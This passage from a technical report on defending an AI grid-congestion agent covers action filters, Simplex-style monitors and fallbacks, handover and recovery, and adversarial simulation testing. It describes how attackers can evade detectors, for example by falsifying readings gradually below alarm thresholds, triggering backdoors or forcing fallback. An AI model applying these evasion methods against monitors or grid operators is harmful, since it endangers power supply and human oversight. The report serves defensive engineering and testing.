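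Later work handles much larger systems. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) reformulated grid problems, including the grid's physical equations, so that modern verifiers could solve them. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) report the first verification of all operating constraints for large neural networks that imitate optimal power flow, the calculation of the cheapest dispatch within the grid's limits. Their grids had 57 to 793 buses. During training, they also estimated the worst possible constraint violation and penalised the neural network for it.

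This made the worst violations substantially smaller, but a verified network may still produce some, because the proof may show only that a line can't exceed its limit by more than a certain amount. The networks that are easiest to verify predict every voltage on the grid, so the flows can be calculated with simple algebra, but the predictions may not balance supply and demand exactly. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1%, which is 80 MW on a grid with 8,000 MW of demand.

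An attacker can also falsify a controller's inputs without invalidating the proof. The networks that Giraud and colleagues verified take demand as their input, so if someone falsifies it, they produce settings for the wrong demand. A useful proof for the congestion agent would have to cover both the true flow and the displayed flow, and show that the true flow gets back under 100 MW whatever the attacker displays. Li and colleagues describe how their verifier can treat a controller and a model of the physical system as one calculation and follow it step by step. Verifying the agent's response to an overload that spans three readings this way might be manageable on a small grid, though actions that open breakers change the grid's equations and add many cases.

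Verification has an advantage against backdoors. A proof that the agent acts on every reading from 105 to 115 MW covers readings that end in .37, so a backdoor with that trigger couldn't pass. A backdoor could still pass if its trigger fell outside the proven range, for example if the trigger was a particular date and the engineers had fixed the proof to a different one. Any change to the model's weights also requires a new proof.

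### Checking the action before it goes out

An action filter is a program without machine learning that simulates each action the agent proposes and rejects any that would break a physical limit. For example, if the agent proposes to open a breaker and the simulation shows that this would raise the load on the neighbouring line to 130 MW, above its limit, the filter blocks the command before it reaches SCADA. Because this check doesn't depend on why the agent chose the action, it can block harmful actions caused by poisoned training, a backdoor or an injected instruction.

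The filter's main drawback is the time it takes. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis timed a similar check on the 14-bus grid, simulating one operating point under almost every possible line outage and testing its stability. It took 0.22 seconds on average. That is fast enough to check one action every five minutes, but checking 1,000 alternatives would take 220 seconds, and a larger grid would take longer. Omnes and colleagues considered controllers that rely heavily on simulation too computationally demanding to run online. A neural network can do the check about 3,000 times as fast, but the filter would then be another learned model that an attacker could mislead.

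A filter fails if it uses the same falsified data as the agent. Suppose the example line carries 110 MW, the display shows 85 MW, and the agent proposes a change that would add 5 MW. The filter calculates a flow of 90 MW, or 120 MW if the neighbouring line fails. Both figures are just within the limits, so it approves the change. The true flow rises to 115 MW and would reach 145 MW if the neighbouring line failed. The safety checker in Xia's solar experiment had the same weakness.

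If an attacker hides an overload, the agent may do nothing, which leaves the filter no action to reject. The filter should therefore also simulate taking no action at every reading, and alert the operators if that would leave a line above its limit. It also needs at least one measurement that the attacker can't reach, such as the sag sensor's reading, and its own protected copy of the line ratings.

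Harm that builds up slowly is harder to catch. A filter that checks only one step ahead would allow the badly timed battery discharge described earlier, because the discharge breaks no limit at the time. Simulating several hours ahead would help, but it takes longer and depends on forecasts that an attacker may also have falsified.

### Which defence for which attack

For the congestion agent, the first purchase should be a secured meter or an independent sensor on the example line. It gives the detectors a reading to check others against, and without it the filter can let through the action the attacker wants. The filter should come second because it covers several attack routes. Adversarial training and verification are more useful once the agent has at least one reliable reading. None of these measures replaces the provenance records and signed model files described earlier.

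| Defence | Attack routes it addresses | Main cost | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured meters, independent sensors | False readings | Hardware, separate communications | Tampering before the reading is signed; a shared network |
| Consistency tests, learned detectors | Crude or sudden false readings | False alarms, delay | Matched readings, slow changes, inputs crafted against the detector |
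| Moving-target defence | Coordinated false readings that rely on knowledge of the grid or its sensor labels | Less efficient flows, or delay and complexity | Relearning the grid; a stolen seed; tampering before the labels change |
| Adversarial training | Small false readings; line disconnections, if included in training | Computing time | Attacks outside the training set; readings identical to a healthy grid |
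| Formal verification | Any false reading or backdoor trigger within the proven range | Computing time, limits on model size | Inputs outside the range, an inaccurate grid model, an unverified update |
| Action filter | Harmful actions from poisoning, backdoors, prompt injection or misleading inputs | Simulation time | Falsified data shared with the agent; harm that builds up over many steps |

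## Falling back and recovering

An attack can defeat any of these defences, so the operator also needs a way to take control from the congestion agent and later give it back. At both steps, the operator has incomplete evidence and must decide how far to trust the agent.

### When to stop trusting the agent

Some signs justify removing the agent at once. If the model file no longer matches its digital signature, the operator should remove the agent before finding out whether an intruder or a botched update is the cause. A flow reading that disagrees with another sensor is weaker evidence, because a worn meter could explain it.

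Signs of interference in the control computer are useful because they can appear before anything goes wrong on the grid. *S3A* (2012) describes a safety system that monitors the state of the control computer as well as the physical plant, whereas earlier designs of this type monitored only the plant.

Waiting for a second sign reduces false alarms, but most alarms will still be false if attacks are rare. CISA advises operators to compare false alarms with the number of real events. If the detector causes one unnecessary handover a month and a real attack happens once in ten years, 120 of the 121 handovers in that decade are false. False alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Operators who are used to switching the agent straight back on will probably do the same during a real attack.

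It helps to make false alarms cheap as well as rare. Suppose the fallback carries 10 MW less on the example line than the agent would, and replacement power costs an extra $30 per MWh. Each hour in fallback costs at most $300, so twelve false alarms a year, each leading to four hours in fallback, cost at most $14,400. At that price, the operator can afford to leave the agent off until someone has found what caused the alarm.

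If only a few sensors are suspect, the operator may not need to remove the whole agent. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes a controller that estimates which sensors are under attack and disables only those. When the estimate is uncertain, the controller makes a small probing action, chosen so that uncompromised and falsified sensors should give different readings. The congestion agent's operator could discharge the battery by 5 MW and check which meters show the expected change. This requires enough uncompromised meters to calculate the flow without the others, and an attacker who knows the grid well might fake the response. The method doesn't help if the model itself is compromised.

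### Three ways to fall back

The simplest fallback is to hold the last safe setting, so that generators, the battery and breakers stay as they are. This needs no readings and causes no sudden changes, but it works only while conditions stay similar. For example, a battery discharging at 10 MW with 20 MWh left will be empty in two hours. If a false reading is already hiding an overloaded line, holding the setting leaves it overloaded. The agent may also have chosen its latest setting because of the attack, so the control system should store the last setting that passed an independent check.

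Rule-based automation can correct an overload. For example, if the flow stays above 100 MW for a minute, a rule might reduce generator A's output and increase generator B's until the flow falls below 95 MW. Engineers can read the whole program and test every branch. The rule-based response will usually cost more than the agent's solution because it leaves out cheaper options, and it fails in situations the engineers didn't foresee, such as generator A already being off.

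Manual control is the most flexible fallback. An operator can telephone a substation and ask someone to read the meter, or send a crew to work a breaker after attackers erased the computers. But people are slower than a program and can follow only a few problems at once. If a tampered update disables the agents on ten lines at the same time, one operator can't relieve all ten within 15 minutes.

The three can work in sequence. The equipment holds its setting during the handover, the rules bring the flow down, and people then decide what to do next. Large fleets of devices need a gradual handover, because if 100,000 home batteries stop discharging at once, the fallback itself removes 500 MW from the grid.

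### The Simplex design

The Simplex architecture is a standard way to combine a complex controller with a simple one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a backup controller, a monitor that checks for imminent violations of safety limits, and a switch. In the classic design, engineers verify everything except the high-performance controller. In Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

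*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't have to match the main controller's abilities. The congestion agent's backup must bring the load on each line below its limit, but it doesn't have to do so cheaply.

The monitor must switch while the backup can still succeed. For the example line, a simple measure of the minutes to spare is:

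h = 15 − t − 2 − (F − 100) / 5

Here t is the number of minutes since the overload began, F is the true flow in megawatts, the handover takes 2 minutes, and the backup can remove 5 MW a minute. If F is 111 MW, h is 5.8 at minute 5, 0.8 at minute 10 and −4.2 at minute 15. A monitor that checks every five minutes must therefore switch to the backup by minute 10, because at minute 15 the backup could no longer succeed.

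Damare, Roy and colleagues derived a switching rule of this type, with a mathematical proof, in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (2022). They used a barrier certificate, a function of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state. If the function is positive when the backup takes over, the backup can keep the system safe from then on. At each step, the monitor predicts the function's value one step ahead and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. The backup takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the system gets too close to the edge of the range where the error calculation is valid.

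Damare and colleagues tested the Simplex design on a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network trained with reinforcement learning kept the solar inverter's voltage within 3% of its target. The backup was a droop controller, a conventional controller that responds in proportion to deviations. The neural network is worth using because it brought the voltage to its target in about 30% less time than the backup. The researchers then searched 100,000 starting states in each of three configurations for ones that would make the neural network fail, and found 8, 6 and 5. The network broke the voltage limits from all of these states when it ran alone, but from none of them with Simplex.

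In a test with a controller that kept raising the voltage, the backup took over only about three time steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded the limit. Switching this late lets the neural network stay in control most of the time.

The monitor's main weakness against the attacker in the threat model is that it needs to know the true state. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilience in computer-controlled physical systems, notes that Simplex does not address falsified sensors. If the display shows 100 MW on the example line, a monitor that relies on it detects no overload and never starts counting the minutes. Damare and colleagues proved safety for a monitor that receives the true state and left noise and other uncertainty to future work. Like the action filter, the monitor and the backup therefore need a reading that the attacker can't reach. They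 should also run on separate hardware from the agent, as in an earlier version of Simplex that *S3A* describes.

Verifying the backup can be difficult too, especially if it is a conventional optimisation program. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used checks while the system runs instead of verifying the backup in advance. Their simulated aircraft avoided collisions even though the neural networks flying them occasionally gave unsafe commands. This widens the choice of backup, but the checks take computing time.

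### The handover, minute by minute

In this illustrative timeline, an attacker at one substation understates the flow on a line by about 10%. A secured meter at the other end of the line still gives the true value.

| Minute | True flow | Displayed flow | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 MW | 100 MW | The overload begins, and falsified readings hide it |
| 5 | 111 MW | 100 MW | The reading fails a cross-check against the secured meter |
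| 10 | 111 MW | 100 MW | A second failure confirms the problem, and the control system shuts out the agent |
| 12 | 111 MW | 100 MW | The rule-based backup starts moving generation, taking 5 MW a minute off the line |
| 14.2 | 100 MW | Ignored | The line is back at its continuous rating |

Removing 11 MW at 5 MW a minute takes 2.2 minutes, so the backup finishes 48 seconds before the 15-minute limit. It succeeds only because it uses the secured meter.

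Small changes would use up the 48 seconds. With one more confirmation cycle, the agent would lose control at minute 15 and the overload would last until after minute 19. If a person had to take over and needed four minutes instead of two, the overload would end just after minute 16. The backup would also be too late for a line carrying 116 MW, because it can remove only 15 MW between minutes 12 and 15.

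The timeline also breaks the earlier requirement that the fallback be in control within 6 minutes. It assumes faster generators than the earlier time budget, which allowed 6 minutes for moving generation. If moving generation took the full 6 minutes, the backup would finish at minute 18. Checking every 2 minutes would solve both problems. The second failure would come at minute 4 and the backup would start at minute 6, so even the slower generators would finish by minute 12.

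The operator can also respond in proportion to the evidence. At the first failed check, the control system could discharge the battery enough to take 5 MW off the line, which is easy to reverse if the alarm is false. The backup would then have only 6 MW left to remove.

### Attackers who want the fallback

An attacker who can't mislead the agent may try to get it removed from control. Repeating one obviously false reading could be enough to trigger the handover to the fallback. The attacker might hope that the fallback is easier to mislead or that the alarm will distract operators from something else. The attacker might also do it for money if the fallback's rule always pays the same generator to produce more.

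A more sensitive detector makes it easier for an attacker to provoke a handover to the fallback, while a less sensitive one makes it easier to hide an overload. The operator can avoid much of this tradeoff by testing the fallback against the same threat model as the agent. If the line stays within its limits whether the agent or the fallback is in control, provoking a handover achieves little beyond some extra cost.

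The return to normal operation also needs protection. If the agent regains control automatically as soon as the readings agree, an attacker could repeatedly force it out and let it return, making generators and the battery swing back and forth. A minimum time in fallback prevents rapid swings, and staff should treat repeated handovers as a possible attack, even if each one looks like a meter fault.

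### What human operators add

People can use information that nobody gave the model. An operator may know that a crew is working on a meter or notice that a substation's readings have been suspiciously steady all morning. Operators can also deal with events that the designers of the agent and the fallback did not anticipate. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as independent voltage readings or what they see and hear at the equipment.

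How much this helps depends on the time available. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that offers transmission operators several plans for preventing congestion over the next 24 hours and leaves them in full control. An operator with hours to spare can compare the plans and ask a colleague, but in a live overload the operator's thinking time becomes the limit. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) produces recommendations in under three seconds and leaves the final decision to the operator. That figure doesn't include the time the operator needs to understand and check a recommendation, which a control room has to measure for itself.

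People may also trust the model too much. This tendency, called automation bias, leads them to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the system didn't flag. Operators can easily miss a hidden overload, because the agent gives them no advice to question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

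Results like this may exaggerate the problem for trained operators. Of the studies reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. Control-room staff are experts with a strong reason to be careful, but they work at night, under time pressure and with many alarms. The evidence supports giving them a real role, but not relying on them to catch every error.

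Screen design and procedures can reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found people rely less on wrong advice if they must make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. This procedure suits next-day planning better than a 15-minute emergency. Explanations help when they make the advice easy to check, but otherwise they can increase over-reliance. For the congestion agent, showing the secured meter's reading beside the displayed flow would probably be more useful than a paragraph about the agent's reasoning.

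CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Suppose five shift teams share 40 overloads a year, or eight each. If an agent clears 95% of them, two are left, and at least three teams get no practice that year. Regular shifts without the agent, alongside restoration exercises, would help maintain these skills.

### Two recoveries

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the SCADA systems of electricity distribution companies in western Ukraine and switched off substations remotely. At the worst-affected company, they disconnected 30 substations. About 230,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. The attackers also erased computers, damaged communication equipment, cut the backup power at the operations centre and flooded a call centre so that customers couldn't report outages.

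Crews restored power by going to the substations and closing breakers by hand, so they didn't have to repair the damaged computers first. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the companies had people who knew how to use them. A company that removed manual controls or the staff who can reach them would lose this option.

The attack left up to 73 MWh of electricity undelivered. That would be within the congestion agent's illustrative limit of 100 MWh, but a six-hour outage would break the requirement to reconnect everyone within two hours. An operator needs both limits because the total can be small even when some customers lose power for a long time.

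Much less is public about a British case from July 2026. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that a small generator was offline for four days after a cyberattack that The Telegraph's sources linked to Iran. ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant* reports that it appears to have been a gas generator. The government confirmed that an incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" and said the wider energy system was never at risk.

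Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers got in or why recovery took four days. In TechRadar's *How did Iran manage to knock a UK power generator offline*, Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security company Huntress asked whether smaller operators are prepared to contain and recover from such attacks. James Griffiths, a former GCHQ adviser, told Help Net Security that four days could be quick, depending on the scale of the attack. Staff might have spent the time replacing equipment, or kept a working plant offline until they were sure the attackers had gone.

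Other small operators may have had long outages that were never made public. A government source said the site was far below the size at which generators must legally report cyber incidents, according to World Israel News' *Iranian hackers shut down UK power plant for days* (2026).

Neither case is known to have involved an attack on an AI model. The Ukrainian case is still good evidence that a manual fallback can work on a real grid under attack. The British case shows that a fallback for the whole grid (here, other power stations) doesn't necessarily get the affected site running again.

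### Returning the agent to service

In the original Simplex design, once the backup takes over, it stays in control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural network and to retrain it after its mistake. Damare and colleagues used the same approach, and their neural network usually regained control within a fraction of a second.

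Such a quick return suits a passing disturbance, but it is dangerous after an intrusion. The line may be back under 100 MW while the attacker is still in the substation. Retraining on data from the incident could help the attacker, who would be supplying some of the training examples. After a suspected attack, people should therefore decide when the agent returns.

Before repairing anything, staff should copy the model file, its settings and the logs, because reinstalling the software can destroy the evidence of how the attacker got in. CISA recommends logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and giving the system an identity separate from people and other machines. Investigators can then distinguish the AI system's commands from an operator's. If a spare computer is available, they can study the original while other staff prepare the spare to replace it.

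The replacement should be a signed version from before the intrusion. Tjhay and colleagues assume that operators keep models in secure IT systems and can quickly restore or retrain them. Restoring a model works only if the stored copy is clean. If the attacker had access for three weeks and the operator retrains the agent weekly, the last three versions are suspect. If the supplier planted a backdoor a year ago, every version since then contains it, so restoring one of them won't help.

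Staff then have to check the data that has arrived since the intrusion began. A program can compare the three weeks of readings with those from the secured meter and with other independent records. Doubtful readings should stay out of the training archive. Staff also need to check the stored line ratings and breaker positions, because restoring the model doesn't correct them.

Next, the agent runs in shadow mode, where it receives live data and proposes actions but can't carry them out. Engineers compare its proposals with what the fallback or the operators did. At 40 overloads a year, four weeks of shadow mode would include only about three, so engineers also need to test the agent on recorded overloads and a replay of the attack. Like an accuracy test, shadow mode can miss a backdoor.

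The agent can then regain its authority in steps. The conditions here are illustrative:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Propose actions that nobody carries out | Four weeks of live data, 100 recorded overloads and the replayed attack, with no unsafe proposal |
| Advice | Propose actions for an operator to approve | One month in which operators find no unexplained proposal |
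| Small actions | Discharge the battery by up to 10 MW without approval | One month with no unexplained handover |
| Wider control | Change generator output, and later switch breakers | Approval from operations and security staff before each extension |

An unexplained failure at any stage should send the agent back to shadow mode. If investigators can't establish how the attacker got in, the agent should go no further than giving advice, because the same route may still be open.

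## Testing under attack in simulation

Engineers mostly use a simulator to test whether the congestion agent meets its requirement under attack, because they can't falsify readings thousands of times in a live control room. A blackout in the simulator harms nobody, and engineers can run the same hour again with one thing changed. A good result is less convincing if the agent faced only weak attackers.

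### A test procedure

Testers start by freezing the version of the system they will test. They record a digital fingerprint of the agent's weights, the code that prepares its inputs, the detectors, the action filter and the fallback, along with every setting. Otherwise someone may fix a weakness partway through, and the results won't describe any single version that could be installed. The complete system has to meet the requirement, but testing the agent without its defences as well shows how much they contribute.

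Testers next choose which grids and operating conditions to simulate. The operator's own grid matters most, and a public benchmark allows comparison with other agents. The requirement covers every hour of the past year with any one line out of service. On a grid with 20 lines, that makes 8,760 × 20 = 175,200 starting conditions, and the 15 possible pairs of falsified meters raise the total to about 2.6 million cases. If simulating an hour takes a tenth of a second, one computer can try one simple attack in every case in about three days. Attackers that search for weaknesses need far more runs. Testers can concentrate those runs on the conditions with the least margin, such as a winter peak with an empty battery, and add a random sample in case they have misjudged which conditions are most dangerous.

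Testers first run every scenario without an attack, once with the agent, once with the fallback alone and once with a controller that does nothing. These runs provide a baseline and identify scenarios that end in a blackout with all three. Testers can learn little about an attack from a blackout in one of those scenarios.

The attack runs then repeat the same scenarios with the same weather and demand, so that the attack is the only difference. The attackers get better at choosing false readings, but their access stays the same, at two of the six flow readings:

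| Attacker | How it chooses the false readings |
|---|---|
| Random | Draws errors by chance |
| Scripted | Understates the flow by 25 MW whenever the neighbouring line fails |
| Searching | Tries many false readings at each step and keeps the ones that produce the worst action |
| Learned | Practises over thousands of simulated days to learn when to interfere and when to wait |
| Adaptive | Searches or learns with full knowledge of the detectors, the filter and the fallback |

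An adaptive attacker is a test attacker that knows the defence and optimises against it. For the congestion agent, its problem might be:

maximise the minutes that the true flow spends above 100 MW, over all changes a that satisfy r(z + a) ≤ τ

Here z lists the true readings, a can be nonzero only for the two meters the attacker controls, r is the size of the residual and τ is the alarm threshold. Each further defence adds a condition. For example, if a detector flags sudden jumps, the attacker must keep the change between consecutive readings below its limit.

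For every run, testers record the highest true flow, the minutes of overload in the worst hour, the unserved energy, when the fallback took over, and when the flow was back under 100 MW. These numbers have to come from the simulator's true state, because the attacker has falsified what the agent sees. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks*, the microgrid study described earlier, recorded physical deviations in this way alongside lost reward. The test report should include the number of failed runs and the worst run, since an average can hide both.

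The last step is to inspect the failures. A tester can replay a failed run and restore the false readings to their true values one at a time until the failure disappears. If an attack falsified 24 readings over an hour but only the two just after the line failure mattered, the engineers know which minutes and which meter to protect. After the repair, testers have to run the attacker's search again from the beginning, because replaying the old attack would show only that that attack no longer works.

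### Grid2Op and its competitions

Many published tests of congestion agents use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, France's transmission grid operator. Every five simulated minutes, the agent receives the state of the grid and chooses an action, such as reconnecting a line, rearranging the connections inside a substation or changing a generator's output. Grid2Op then solves the AC power-flow equations to find the new flows.

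RTE and its partners built a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), on this simulator. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which attracted more than 300 participants. Its robustness track used part of the standard 118-bus test grid. The organisers scored each agent on 24 hidden weeks, two from each month. An agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as a controller that does nothing, and 80 for finishing the week, with up to 20 more for cutting operating costs. No agent earned any of those 20 points, and the winner, from the Chinese company Baidu, averaged about 59.

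A run ends as soon as any customer loses supply. This makes survival times easy to compare, but a small outage counts the same as a regional blackout, and the run stops before anyone can restore power. An operator who wants to test against a limit of 100 MWh of unserved energy or a two-hour deadline for reconnection has to extend the simulator.

The robustness track took its name from its opponent, a program that disconnects lines while the agent is running the grid. *Opponent Modeling*, a page in Grid2Op's documentation, explains that the opponent has a budget because it could otherwise end any run at once by cutting every line to one customer. In 2020 it could attack any of ten lines. Each attack disconnected one line for four hours, or 48 steps, and attacks started at least 24 hours apart. The budget grew by one-sixth of a unit per step, or 48 units a day, just enough for one 48-step attack.

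Some newer built-in opponents are less regular. One has the same small chance of attacking at every step, so attacks come once a day on average but the agent can't predict the hour. It also varies how long each attack lasts, and by default it is four times as likely to choose the most exposed line as the least exposed. Another version attacks several areas of the grid separately.

An opponent turned out to matter a great deal. Marot and colleagues compared agents from the robustness track with one from an earlier competition that had no opponent:

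| Agent | Opponent available in training? | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2020 winner | Yes | 71 | 61 |
| Huawei | Yes | 64 | 52 |
| lujixiang | Yes | 74 | 45 |
| zenghsh3, earlier competition | No | 58 | 19 |
| Rule that only reconnects lines | Not applicable | 26 | 11 |

The agent that had not trained against the opponent lost two-thirds of its score. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the agents came from different teams and used different methods. The ranking of the first three is still informative, because the agent that scored best without attacks scored worst of the three under attack.

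All of the top ten teams also had their agents simulate an action before taking it. In the competition, that simulation started from the grid's true state, which it would not do if the readings were falsified. These scores therefore probably overstate how well the same agents would do against the attacker in the congestion agent's threat model.

### Why a fair opponent makes a weak test

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), which covers the following year's competition, sets out three principles for the opponent. It should be unpredictable, not too aggressive, and equally aggressive toward every participant. The opponent attacked one line at a time and was more likely to pick a heavily loaded one.

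Those are sensible rules for a contest. Omnes and colleagues, who designed the original opponent, also limited it to lines that were subject to maintenance, to keep the contest from being too difficult. The agents had therefore already trained on the loss of each line the opponent could cut.

A security test should imitate a real attacker, who would study one agent, look for the power line whose loss that agent handles badly, and strike when it would do the most damage. Grid2Op's interface would partly support this, since an opponent can see one time step ahead and the agent can't, but the built-in opponents choose their targets at random. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) recommends that simulators stop modelling failures with random opponents and instead test the possible failures exhaustively, use adversaries tailored to the method under test, or both.

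Testers can at least vary how often a random opponent strikes. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) compared the same policies with no disconnections, up to two a day and up to four a day. Agents trained on several goals, including fewer switching operations, kept the grid running longer than an agent trained on a single goal. Tests like these measure how well an agent copes with more frequent random disconnections. They would be more informative about attacks if the opponent also became more skilful.

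### A congestion agent under three attackers

Grid2Op's opponents change the grid and leave the readings accurate. The attackers in the 2025 study by Tjhay and colleagues, described earlier, instead falsified the readings without changing the grid. The agent ran the 14-bus grid and had been trained with a curriculum that moved from easier tasks to harder ones. The researchers ran it for 35 episodes, each lasting up to 28 simulated days (8,064 five-minute steps).

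They used three kinds of attacker. One changed the readings at random. Another queried the agent to estimate gradients, then moved the readings in the direction most likely to change the agent's choice. The third was the attacker trained with reinforcement learning.

The table puts the main measures into symbols. A subscript 0 marks the undisturbed run and a subscript a the run under attack.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
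|---|---|---|
| Relative reward | Rₐ / R₀ | Share of the usual total reward R that the agent still earns |
| Relative reward per action | (Rₐ / Nₐ) / (R₀ / N₀) | The same after dividing by the number of actions N |
| Relative survival | Tₐ / T₀ | Share of the usual number of steps T before the grid fails |
| Changed actions | 1,000 × C / Tₐ | C counts the steps at which the false readings change the agent's choice |
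| Drops in reward | 1,000 × D / Tₐ | D counts the separate dips in reward |
| Degradation time | t_low − t_start | Steps from the start of a dip to its lowest point |
| Recovery time | t_back − t_low | Steps from the lowest point back to normal |

The main measures are relative reward, reward per action and survival. Reward per action is the easiest to misread, because it can rise simply because false readings make the agent act less often. For example, if an agent normally earns 1,000 points with 50 actions but earns 980 with 40 under attack, its reward per action is about 122% of normal.

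Reward and survival mostly stayed above 90% of normal under the random and gradient-estimating attackers, but all three main measures fell below 30% under the learned attacker. The gradient-estimating attacker changed fewer than 2 actions per 1,000 steps, compared with 53 for the learned attacker and 27 for random errors.

The learned attacker did more damage than random errors while changing fewer actions in total. If the undisturbed agent lasts 1,000 steps, it lasts fewer than 300 under the learned attacker, which changes 53 actions per 1,000 and therefore at most 16 before the grid fails. With random errors, the agent lasts more than 900 steps even though at least 24 actions are changed. The timing of the attacks and the choice of false readings therefore mattered more than the number of mistakes.

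The attackers were not matched in strength, so the experiment doesn't show that learning made the difference. The random attacker could make only small changes to readings, while the learned one could blank them or replace them with very large values. Separating the effect of skill from the effect of access would take two more tests, one with a random attacker that can blank readings and one with a learned attacker that can't. If the learned attacker still brought survival below 30% with small changes only, that would be much more worrying for operators, because small changes are harder to detect.

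The study is also limited by its small grid and its use of only one agent, since another agent might do better or worse. The researchers set no pass mark either. Survival of 90% over 28 days means that the grid fails almost three days early, which no operator would accept. The framework is useful because it shows how to compare attackers on the same agent and how to separate robustness from recovery. The study is part of the European project AI4REALNET, which has also produced an evaluation protocol. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the protocol covers robustness, safety and the balance between AI and human decisions.

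### Results on larger grids

Small grids are convenient because researchers can run many scenarios on them. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that Grid2Op's 14-bus grid comes with 1,004 scenarios of 8,064 steps each. Together they cover about 77 years of operation. But success on this grid is weak evidence of success on others. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments on the 14-bus grid, found that agents struggled against an opponent even at that size, and recommended tests on grids with 36 and 118 buses.

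RL2Grid, a benchmark that Marchesini and colleagues developed with grid operators on top of Grid2Op, provides such tests. Each run lasts a month, and the survival rate is the share of that month before the grid fails. The table gives the best result among three common learning algorithms that choose from 50 ways of reconnecting the grid, with or without simple rules to help them.

| Grid | Opponent? | Batteries? | Best survival rate |
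|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | No | No | 0.99 |
| 36 substations | Yes | No | 0.29 |
| 118 substations | No | No | 0.19 |
| 118 substations | Yes | Yes | 0.28 |

On the largest grid with an opponent, the best agent lasted about eight days. Agents did even worse on a similar grid without an opponent, so the opponent can't be the main reason for the early failures. (That grid had no batteries, so the comparison doesn't show that an opponent helps.) The agents had not learned to run a large grid. Better results are possible, because Marchesini and colleagues used standard algorithms with at most 48 hours of training, and a team working on a single grid could tune its agent much further. But an agent has to perform well undisturbed before it is tested under attack, and one that keeps a grid running for five days out of 28 without interference isn't ready.

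The simple rules made a large difference. One of them, which has the agent do nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit, raised the PPO algorithm's survival rate on the 14-substation grid from 0.74 to 0.99. That rule is also an easy target, because an attacker who keeps the reported loads below 95% stops the agent from consulting its neural network at all, however robust the network is. Testers therefore have to attack the neural network and its rules together.

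More recent studies include larger grids but often few runs. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) tested agents on grids of 14, 36 and 118 buses, evaluating them on five unseen weeks for each grid. Only the 118-bus grid, modelled on the French grid as it might look around 2035, included an opponent. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) concerns fleets of small generators and batteries that one operator runs as a single plant. Its defence scored 0.65 on average against adaptive attackers and 0.59 when the layout of the network changed. With ten runs in each case and standard deviations of about 0.2, the difference could easily be due to chance. Combining attacks with layout changes is still good practice, because a real attacker may well strike while a line is out for maintenance.

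### How a test can mislead

An agent may pass a test only because the attacker was weak. The usual sign is that supposedly stronger attackers do no more damage than weaker ones. An attacker that searches should do at least as much harm as one that guesses, if both have the same access. The gradient-estimating attacker changed fewer than 2 actions per 1,000 steps, while random errors changed 27. It may have intervened only rarely, or its estimates may have been poor, so its failure to cause harm is weak evidence that the agent is robust.

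Testers can check the simulated attacker in two ways. First, they can give it more tries. If 1,000 tries per scenario produce 12 failures and 2,000 produce 19, the search isn't finished, and the true number is probably higher than 19. Second, they can let the attacker control all six readings and everything else the agent sees. As argued earlier, no agent can withstand that, so if the attacker still fails, the attacker's code is faulty.

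An attacker that doesn't know about the defence produces a different pattern, with excellent detection rates and attacks that all look alike. Suppose a detector flags any unexplained jump of more than 2 MW. A scripted attacker that lowers the reading by 25 MW in one step gets caught every time, and the test reports 100% detection. An adaptive attacker would falsify the reading gradually, as described earlier, and never trigger the detector. The 100% figure therefore holds only until attackers learn about the defence. The remedy is to train or tune a new attacker against the finished defence, as Haider and colleagues did with ROAM. Some defences also add randomness or hide the gradients that an attacker would follow. If such a defence stops a gradient-based attacker, it should also be tested against one that only tries inputs and observes the outcome.

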